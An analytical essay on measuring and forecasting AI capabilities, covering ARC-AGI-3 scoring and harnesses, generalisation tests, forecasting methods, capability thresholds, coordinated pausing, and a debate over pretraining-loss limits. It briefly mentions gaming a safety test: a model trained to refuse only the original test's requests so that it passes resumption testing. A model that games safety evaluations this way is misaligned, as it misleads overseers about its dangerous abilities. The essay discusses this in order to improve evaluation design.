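The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, which is true partly because of how it selected them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on first sight. Many games had six or more finishers, but the 100% figure does not mean that an average person completes every game.

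Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with a person:

level score = (person's actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished the level. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25%. If the model needs 100, the formula gives 1%, although in official tests the foundation usually stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a person. A cap limits the credit a model can get for using fewer actions than the human figure. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last five fifteenths.

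Low scores are therefore hard to interpret. A model could score 0.5% by finishing only the first level of every five-level game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as a person. The squaring also exaggerates improvement. A model that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as a person would score 7.8%, and one that used 1.26 times as many would score about 63%.

### How fast scores rose

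| Date | Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | About 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best frontier model | 3.0% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best frontier model | Above 90% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Mid-2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard harness | 7.8% |
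| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

Competition entries run under tight limits on computing power, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of commercial models. Sources differ on the 2024 result. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, gives it as 55.5%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 took about five years to rise much above 20%. ARC-AGI-2 went from almost unsolved to almost saturated in 14 months, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to above 60% in about six months.

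A model may solve different tasks each time it is run. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, at a low reasoning setting, passed 185 ARC-AGI-1 tasks in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both. Two models with equal scores may therefore have solved quite different tasks.

### The dispute over harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from the same model in the same month, but the tests differed in what information the model could retain from one move to the next.

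The foundation had decided in March to report official scores without specially built harnesses. It based this decision on a trial in which researchers developed harnesses on three public games and then tried them on the other public games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another game the score stayed at 0.0%. The strategies that the harness's human designers had built into it did not work on the second game.

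Official ARC-AGI-3 tests give every model the same short prompt and carry its replies forward from move to move. A model can therefore leave notes for itself in its replies, but it loses any private reasoning it left out of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objects that this hid what the company's models could do. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when OpenAI turned on two settings, one that preserved the model's reasoning between moves and one that condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed available. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

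ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the version with notes the Standard harness and the version with preserved reasoning the Provider Adapter. The full test of GPT-6 Astra also cost less with the adapter, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens on games that both versions solved at the same reasoning setting.

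OpenAI has a good case for using the adapter to measure what customers can get from Astra. ARC Prize describes the adapter as a general form of memory, unlike the Duke harness, which contained strategies for playing. People who play these games also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Without that memory, a model has to be good at writing notes as well as at learning the game.

The standard score is better for comparing models, because every developer's model runs on the same harness. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is a smaller improvement over Sol but still a large one.

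### Better at novelty, or trained for the format?

One explanation for the rise is that models have become better at learning new tasks. Another is that developers have trained them on so many similar puzzles and games that the hidden ones are no longer very new. Both can be true, and how much of the rise each explains may differ between benchmarks.

The foundation believes that training on similar puzzles, whether deliberate or not, contributed to models' results on the first two benchmarks. A developer can have a model invent new grid puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times would cover most of the kinds of puzzle that the hidden set could contain. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think during a test. The model matched numbers to colours using ARC's own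 code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

This shows that the model had trained on ARC material, but not how much of its score came from that. The public puzzles had been online for years. *PotARCin* notes that OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 training set too.

The 2025 competition gives a better idea of how much targeted training can achieve. The winning team, from Nvidia, trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on artificial puzzles, then trained it further on the examples in each test puzzle before it answered. The model scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, whereas the best frontier model in May of that year had scored 3.0%. On Compositional-ARC, a small specialised model also beat much larger general ones.

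But familiarity with the format cannot be enough on its own. The foundation reports that models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, even though their pretraining data must have included many discussions of it. Models did better when they could reason at length about each puzzle. Developers may have trained that reasoning on similar puzzles, so this does not rule out the second explanation.

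Recall of particular games is unlikely to explain Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The Duke harness is an example of narrow preparation, with near-perfect play on one game and none on another. Astra, by contrast, scored 99.9% with the adapter across all 55 semi-private games, which share few mechanics with the public ones. According to ARC Prize, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That figure must be for runs with the adapter, since a model that efficient would score far more than the 62.7% Astra scored without it. Astra also wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it developed itself, as one would expect if it was learning the games.

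Leaks are possible but would have to be extensive. Testing a commercial model on the semi-private games means sending them to its developer's servers, and the foundation accepts the small risk this creates. Testing on the fully private games would remove this risk. The foundation considers ARC-AGI-3 beaten when a model reaches human-level efficiency averaged over all the private games, and the semi-private set is only half of them.

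Broad training on similar games is harder to rule out. The foundation released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, so developers had more than a year to study the format before Astra appeared. They could have generated thousands of grid games with unstated rules. A model trained on these would already have learned to press each key, see what moves and look for a goal, so it would have to learn only the details of each new game.

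With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting, "none", which could fit this explanation. If it had needed to work out each game from nothing, it might have done much worse without reasoning. But it could still learn from the results of its earlier moves, so the score is not conclusive.

The foundation's assessments have varied by model. In March it wrote that language models "remain bound to task-specific training", and that their reasoning works only in fields where they have enough knowledge and can check their answers. In September its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra a "meaningful step change" in solving new environments and in how efficiently it learns to solve them. His statement appears in OpenAI's announcement of the model, and OpenAI had a strong incentive to choose the most favourable words. The statement still carries some weight, because it is about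 novel tasks and comes from an organisation that had openly suspected earlier models of training for the format.

Testing models on more puzzles in the same format would not show which explanation is right. *PotARCin* introduces P-ARC, a new set of grid puzzles, and places its difficulty between that of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A model that had memorised the older public puzzles would do badly on P-ARC, but one that had trained on millions of similar puzzles would do well. P-ARC is also public, so later models may train on it.

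A more useful test would keep each game's rules but change how the game looks and how the player controls it. For instance, the tester could replace the coloured grid with a list of objects and their positions, and the keys with typed commands. Some drop in scores would be normal, so people should play both versions too. If models' scores dropped much more than people's, that would show that the models' skill depends heavily on the format.

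A developer could settle whether training for the format explains the score by training two copies of a model, one of them with all grid games and puzzles removed from its data. If that copy still learned the hidden games about as efficiently as the other, training for the format could not explain the score. Only the developers can do this with a frontier model. An easier step would be for OpenAI to let an independent auditor search Astra's training data for games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Finding none would greatly strengthen the case that Astra is good at learning new tasks. If the auditor found thousands, the score could still reflect real learning, but it would be much weaker evidence of how Astra would do on a task nobody had prepared it for.

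## What generalisation tests add to capability forecasts

Developers publish most of their scores in fields they train for, such as mathematics and coding. A forecast about any other field needs an assumption about how far gains in those fields carry over, even if the forecaster never states it.

Suppose the best model's score on both a maths test and a coding test rose from 38% in 2024 to 82% in 2026. A forecaster wants to know how well the 2026 model can diagnose faults in church organs from a technician's notes. There is little text about this work, and no developer has bought training data for it. The 2024 model correctly diagnosed 17% of the faults on a test that nobody has run since.

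If models have one general ability, the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a forecast. Say that the maths and coding tests have a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1. The scores then put the 2024 model's ability at 140 and the 2026 model's at 160. If the organ test has the same slope, the 17% puts its difficulty at about 156, and the forecast for 2026 is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.1 × (160 − 156))) = 60%

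If skill comes from coverage, the forecast stays at 17%, because the model has had no more practice with organs.

Someone who measures kinds of generalisation separately would first sort the problems by what they require. Suppose 90% of the maths and coding problems need only new combinations of familiar steps, and 10% need a new method. Suppose also that models improved from 42% to 91% on the first group and stayed at zero on the second, which gives the same overall scores of 38% and 82%. If only 40% of organ faults need just new combinations and the rest need a new method, the forecast is 0.4 × 91%, or 36%. This assumes that skill at combining steps carries over from maths and coding to organs. DELTA's results make that doubtful, because a small model combined skills much better in programs than OMEGA's model did in mathematics.

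| View | Organ score in 2026 | Organ score once maths and coding reach 90% | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 60% | 75% | Any gain in general ability |
| Coverage | 17% | 17% | Training data about organs |
| Separate kinds | 36% | 40% | Progress on problems that need a new method |

The maths and coding scores fit all three forecasts equally well. A test of 100 organ faults would be enough to tell them apart.

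### A forecast that rested on a failure

Capability forecasts can depend on how well models generalise. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 if developers kept scaling up their models. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 blog post, replied that this depends on whether language models are capable of general reasoning, which it defined as careful step-by-step thinking that also works in new situations. If they are not, and neither larger models nor added tools can make up for it, human-level AI needs at least one more breakthrough, and trends in existing scores are little help in predicting when that will come.

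The author found three pieces of evidence against general reasoning most compelling:

- Models did badly at "blocks world", in which they have to plan how to rearrange coloured blocks. Larger models did better, but even the largest failed almost completely when researchers disguised the problem by changing its words.
- Models were bad at planning trips and scheduling meetings.
- Models were bad at ARC puzzles, which are fairly easy for smart people.

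The disguised block problems were the strongest evidence, because they suggested that larger models had improved only by training on more examples of the familiar version. But some disguises had one object "feast" another, and others used random strings of characters that would confuse people too. The planning test also had errors. A commenter found a meeting problem whose official solution relied on a travel time missing from the question.

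Another, less pessimistic explanation is that the failures came from occasional mistakes adding up. A model that makes a mistake on 5% of steps will complete a 15-step plan only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵), even if it can do every kind of step. In that case, making the model more reliable would be enough to fix the failures.

The author gave a 65% chance that the existing architecture, with tools, would improve enough to do original AI research. Then OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which did much better on both the plain and the disguised blocks. The author added a note to the post saying that this should make people significantly more inclined to think language models can reason generally. The improvement on the disguised blocks matters most, because extra practice on the familiar version could explain the improvement on the plain ones.

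The argument that a lasting failure would delay human-level AI still holds, but it would be a mistake to assume that a failure in the models of mid-2024 was likely to last. A score near zero doesn't show how close a model is to succeeding, as DELTA's long plateau before a sudden jump also illustrates. The author had considered larger models and added tools as possible remedies, but the improvement came from better post-training, which the author had set aside as too vague to evaluate.

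People who extrapolated trends missed it too. Ho and colleagues calculated that a straight line fitted to the best models' capability scores up to the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They attribute the underestimate to reasoning models, and note that they chose the date as the worst case for their method.

A commenter on the post argued that a missing ability should make forecasts more uncertain as well as later. If language models lack some ability, a smaller system that has it might be competitive, and very powerful systems could arrive sooner than the trend suggests.

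### Predicting scores on tests that nobody has run

Forecasters can check their assumptions by predicting a score before anyone measures it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* tested its method, BenchPress, this way on 27 models. BenchPress predicted each model's scores using only data from models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

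The last of these figures makes the predictions look more accurate than they were, because the researchers counted each revealed score as a prediction with no error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are revealed, 40% of the errors are automatically zero. In a separate test that hid half of each model's scores and measured error only on the hidden ones, the median error was 4.6 points.

BenchPress was less accurate for benchmarks that had few recorded scores, a wide spread of scores, or no other benchmark with closely correlated scores. A test of an unfamiliar kind of generalisation is likely to have few scores and no closely correlated benchmark, so the method is likely to be least accurate where forecasters most need help. The BenchPress paper says that running a benchmark can still reveal how a model performs on new kinds of data.

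Ho and colleagues predicted METR's time horizons from their combined capability score. On their original scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65, the formula is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

This gives a predicted time horizon of 181 minutes for GPT-5, while METR's own figure was about 137. Small differences in capability have a large effect because the predicted time horizon depends exponentially on capability. A difference of 0.2 units doubles it, and the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other.

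The combined score also doesn't show specialisation, such as Claude models being especially good at fixing software. Choosing a single benchmark that looks relevant is no more reliable. Time horizons are based mostly on software tasks, yet predicting them from SWE-bench Verified scores was less accurate than assuming that every model had the average time horizon.

An index that closely fits past models can still predict the next one poorly. The news site AIgazine reports that Epoch's index explained 92% of the variation in time horizons and implied a time horizon of 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure was 4 hours 50 minutes, nearly twice as long, according to AXRP's podcast episode *47* (2026).

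*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used Anthropic's own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks, and explained over 99% of the variation. It predicted a time horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7, which is hard to check because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Anthropic then changed the index, calculating the next model's value from 11 evaluations instead of 25, according to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. This shifted all the values slightly, so the analyst had to refit the relationship between the index and time horizon.

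### Rating what each task demands

The methods above predict a model's overall score on a benchmark. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, tried to predict whether a model would get each individual question right. Their method, ADeLe, has four steps:

1. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and understanding of other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0 (the question doesn't need this ability) to 5 or more. The ratings cover 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.
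2. The researchers run the model they want to study on these questions.
3. They estimate its ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.
4. They train a simple statistical program to predict the model's successes from the ratings, together with a measure of how easy each question is to guess.

For example, if a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, it will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question requires a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2.

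Two of ADeLe's scales are close to kinds of novelty. Atypicality measures how unusual a question is, and so how unlikely a model is to have memorised it. Volume measures how much work a question contains. A question with ten easy sums has a higher volume than a question with one, but needs no more mathematical ability. ADeLe has no scale for new combinations or new methods, so it cannot replace tests of those.

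Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They compared ADeLe with a version of Llama fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question. The first two rows of the table show averages over 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

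| Prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe, average | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama, average | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| ADeLe for GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| ADeLe for o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The two methods predicted equally well on familiar tasks, but ADeLe gained a growing advantage as the questions became less familiar. Someone who tested the predictions only in-distribution could easily have missed this advantage.

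ADeLe's predictive accuracy on new benchmarks fell most for reasoning models such as o1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the questions did not cover enough combinations of demands, and that too few were hard enough to make the best models fail. The highest-scoring model they studied, o1, already got 84% of the questions right, so assessing current models would probably require harder questions and longer scales.

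### Task lengths in different fields

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its main figures come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When it compared other domains, it found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

Forecasts depend heavily on the growth rate. Suppose a field's time horizon is a thousandth of software's, or about ten doublings behind. It will reach today's software level in 40 months if it doubles every four months, but in 80 if it doubles every eight.

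The general-ability view predicts similar growth from different starting points, and such growth counts against the strictest version of the coverage view. But METR can find a trend only in fields that have suitable tests, and developers may have trained their models for those tests. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about a field like organ repair.

Other studies have found large differences in AI performance between kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of 112 seconds. People scored about 73% on it. The best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%, although models could already do some programming tasks that take people much longer. These scores are now out of date.

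Growth rates may also differ between fields. *Think Fast* (2026) measured time horizons over a broader set of fields, with models answering without written-out reasoning. It found a doubling time of 373 days, compared with METR's 182 days for models with reasoning and tools. The studies differ in fields and conditions, so we cannot tell how much of the gap each difference explains. The results for individual fields suggest that growth rates vary, but these results are noisy.

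Task length also leaves much of the variation in a model's success on software tasks unexplained. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must explain the difference between the first two groups. If most of the tasks it always failed required a new method, for instance, its time horizon would be a poor guide to its performance in jobs with many such problems.

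Counting doublings of AI time horizons can mislead forecasters, because equal ratios don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

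### Testing whether developers can predict their own models

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan's post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposes a way to test what a developer may know about its model beyond what public scores reveal. In a prediction evaluation, the developer sees the results of one set of tests and predicts the results of another set before anyone runs them. Chan reasons that a developer who cannot predict these results probably cannot predict how the model will behave in the world, where conditions vary much more.

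Chan describes how a regulator might check whether a developer's staff can predict how their model will perform on new tests. The regulator writes tests that cover the same category of task as the developer's own but with more varied inputs. It describes the tests to the staff in a monitored room, where they cannot run the model, and asks them to predict whether the model will succeed at each task. It then compares their predictions with the results. If the staff do little better than chance, the regulator has a reason to trust the developer's other claims less and to ask for more testing.

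Chan treats 50% as roughly the chance level for yes-or-no predictions, but that standard is too low when outcomes are lopsided. If a model fails 90 of 100 tasks, someone who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. BenchPress, a formula that uses only public results, could provide another baseline for overall scores. If a developer's forecasts are no better than the formula's, its inside knowledge is not improving them.

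The new tests should also differ from the old ones in a known way. A developer might predict a model's performance well on reworded questions but badly on longer tasks, and a single figure for prediction accuracy would hide this. Someone relying on the developer's judgement about week-long projects needs to know how accurate the developer's predictions are for longer tasks.

Chan raises several doubts about testing developers' predictions. Running more tests on the model may be simpler, and could be enough to show that it is safe. Perhaps nobody can predict results well, in which case the exercise would not distinguish one developer from another. A regulator might want to penalise underestimates of dangerous abilities more heavily than overestimates, since they could do more harm, but developers would then have a reason to overestimate everything. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning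 behind each prediction. Developers could start by running such evaluations internally, where they have less incentive to cheat.

### What to record, and how often

A forecaster who keeps only one overall score for each model cannot later tell which kind of generalisation improved. The following records would make that possible.

| Kind | What to record | What it helps to forecast |
|---|---|---|
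| Robustness | How often answers change between wordings, and between attempts at the same wording | Reliability in ordinary use |
| New combinations | Scores on the separate parts, on familiar combinations and on new ones | Work that mixes known skills |
| Length and difficulty | The level at which accuracy falls to 50% | When longer or more complex jobs become feasible |
| New methods | Successes over many attempts, the method used and any partial progress | Work for which the familiar method fails |
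| Transfer between fields | Scores in an untrained field before and after training in another | Fields with little data |
| Wholly new tasks | Score, number of actions or attempts, and harness | Jobs that nobody prepared the model for |

Only developers can make the before-and-after comparison for frontier models. Outsiders can keep a private test in a neglected field, like the one on organ faults, and run it on each new model. This will show whether gains in maths and coding come with gains elsewhere, but not what caused an improvement.

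Partial progress is especially worth recording when a model scores zero on a test. A plan for a disguised blocks problem counts as a failure whether it goes wrong at the first step or the last, even though the latter gets further.

Testing models once a year would not be enough. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that the time horizons of recent models have doubled about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold a year. Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that her January forecasts for software engineering in 2026 already seemed much too conservative with ten months of the year left.

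A sensible schedule is to run the full set of tests for each major release and whenever a developer changes its training method, as OpenAI did with o1-preview. Between releases, a smaller set every three months would cover updates to existing models. Each round needs some new problems, in case developers have trained on the old ones, and some unchanged private problems to keep results comparable between rounds.

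Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated capability scores to see how soon their method would detect a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. With moderate noise, the method took two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A forecaster should therefore wait for a second round of results, or a similar change on another test, before revising a long-range forecast.

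Forecasters should also write down each prediction before they see the results, with a range and the assumption behind it. A forecaster who writes only "substantial improvement" can explain away almost any result. In the organ example, a prediction of "60%, because skill is general" would be clearly wrong if the model scored 20%.

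## What generalisation tests mean for thresholds and pauses

Developers and governments also use capability tests to decide when to add safeguards, hold back a model or stop training. They usually base such a decision on a capability threshold, which specifies an ability, a test for it and a required response.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers name in advance the abilities that would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards. One example is helping people with only basic technical knowledge to make and use a biological weapon. To test for this, a developer might ask novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. If the model raises the success rate too much, the developer has to respond, for instance by blocking certain requests or delaying the release.

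The test covers a few tasks under one set of conditions, but the decision concerns everything people might do with the model. The developer therefore has to assume that results on the tested tasks generalise to the others.

### Two kinds of wrong decision

A model can clear a test because the dangerous task was not in it. Suppose a threshold concerns breaking into computer networks, and there are 50 common network designs. Testers build 10 of them, picked at random. The model can break into 4 of the 50. The chance that the test includes none of those 4 is

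(40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ÷ (50 × 49 × 48 × 47) = 0.40

How often this happens in practice depends on how general the models' abilities are. A model with one general ability will rarely succeed on four designs and fail completely on ten others of similar difficulty. A model whose skills depend on what its training data covered could do this, if the four designs were common in that data and the others weren't. Real testers also don't pick tasks at random, because they need tasks that are quick to run and easy to grade.

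Testing a model under the wrong conditions can have the same effect. GPT-5.4 solved 2 of 80 Brainfuck problems with one attempt and no tools, but 79 with a full set of tools. If a developer had promised to act when a model could solve half of them, whether it had to act would have depended on the harness it chose.

The opposite error is to act on a high score that comes from training on the test's format. Suppose the 10 test networks resemble published hacking competitions, and the developer trained the model on thousands of competition problems. The model breaks into 9 of the 10 but none of the other 40. Spiesberger and colleagues found this kind of shallow generalisation in Olmo 3. The developer would then pause even though the model's wider abilities did not justify it. After a few false alarms, its staff might stop taking the threshold seriously.

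A lower threshold reduces the first error and increases the second, so the right level depends on what each one costs. If missing a danger is 50 times as costly as pausing needlessly, a developer should pause whenever the probability of danger is above

1 ÷ (1 + 50) = 2%

Suppose the testers thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance that the model could break into 4 of the 50 designs, and a 90% chance that it could break into none. If the model then fails on all 10 test networks, the 10% falls only to 4.3% (0.04 ÷ 0.94). The developer should still pause, even though the model has cleared the test.

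Controlled variations can reduce both errors. Testers could keep the security flaw in each network the same and change only the layout, then only the number of steps needed to exploit the flaw. If the model's score drops sharply when the layout changes, it probably learned the format. If the model succeeds on a variant after failing on the original, the first test underestimated its ability.

### Coordinated pausing

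One company's pause may achieve little if its rivals keep going. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from GovAI, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model has one, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work.
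4. Researchers analyse the ability, and developers put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement between developers, a single auditor who tests all their models, or a law. Alaga and Schuett warn that an agreement between competitors might break competition law.

The scheme depends on generalisation at more than one point. The initial tests can produce both errors, and an error now affects the whole industry. The rivals' pause is also based on the assumption that an ability found in one company's model is probably present or close in the others. This is reasonable if models have one general ability, but if the first company's model gained the ability from unusual training data, a rival without that data might be pausing unnecessarily.

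Deciding whether to resume is also difficult, because a developer could train its model to refuse the requests in the original test, and the model would then pass it. Passing would not show that the model also refuses when someone rewords a request or splits it into harmless-looking parts. The second round of testing therefore needs requests that differ from those in the first in known ways.

### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

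An ability that nobody thought to test for cannot trigger a threshold or a coordinated pause. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for common limits that do not need a list of dangerous tasks. They would be based on pretraining loss (a model's average error in predicting the next token) and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

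Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures these losses on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. Pachocki links the following abilities to levels of loss.

| Loss | Ability |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
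| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot name |

The numbers look close together because the scale is logarithmic. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 is like choosing among 2.1 equally likely tokens instead of 2.7.

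Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks because benchmarks go out of date. GPT-4 mostly saturated the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he expects loss to stay informative. He also stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He sees this as a reason for a limit, since a model could pass a loss of 0.70 and gain a dangerous ability before anyone had a test for it.

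But it also makes any particular limit hard to justify. The table matches abilities to losses after the fact, and both loss and ability have improved over time. The blogger thezvi asks in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* how much of the correlation exists only because everything keeps improving. Correlations between benchmarks have the same problem when the models come from different years.

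OpenAI may not be far from the range that worries Pachocki. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased model from November has 0.732, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Another improvement of the same size would bring the loss to 0.703. Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS notes in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

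### Can companies compare their losses?

Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, which makes their losses hard to compare. Another difficulty is that developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,200-byte file equally well, with a total error of 240. If one model's system divides the file into 300 tokens and the other's into 240, their losses are 0.80 and 1.00. The difference disappears if the total is divided by the length of the file instead:

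bits per byte = total error ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes) = 240 ÷ (0.693 × 1,200) = 0.29

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests using this unit in future, thezvi reports. Microsoft measured a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses are comparable because both companies divide text in the same way.

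A common unit does not remove the effect of distribution shift. OpenAI's training data may resemble OpenAI's code more closely than Microsoft's training data does. If so, OpenAI's models would get a lower loss on this test without being any better at other work. A shared limit would need a varied test set that no company had written or trained on.

There are doubts about OpenAI's own curve too. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and thezvi notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but does not rule out.

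Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because some of what people write is unpredictable. If the minimum on OpenAI's test is 0.60, the unreleased model removed 18% of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining reducible error. If the minimum is 0.70, it removed 48%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so evenly spaced limits on loss might allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

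### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his own company's losses, praised Pachocki's openness and agreed that AI systems should not improve themselves without human oversight. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

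First, loss does not account for reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives his figures for loss and for Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
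| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased Claude, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the loss curves are comparable. The index scores are not strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public versions.

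From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. If developers had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The unreleased August Claude model also has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower index.

Pachocki had already conceded the general point and proposed combining loss with other measurements. He could also reply that a limit on loss is meant to cap a model's potential, since he regards pretraining as the source of a model's abilities and later training as a way to draw them out. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length but not GPT-4.5, so GPT-4.5's score may be well below what the same pretrained model could have reached with that training. If so, stopping GPT-4.5 first would be reasonable. But a limit on potential still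 would not have stopped o3, which was the more capable model in practice at the time.

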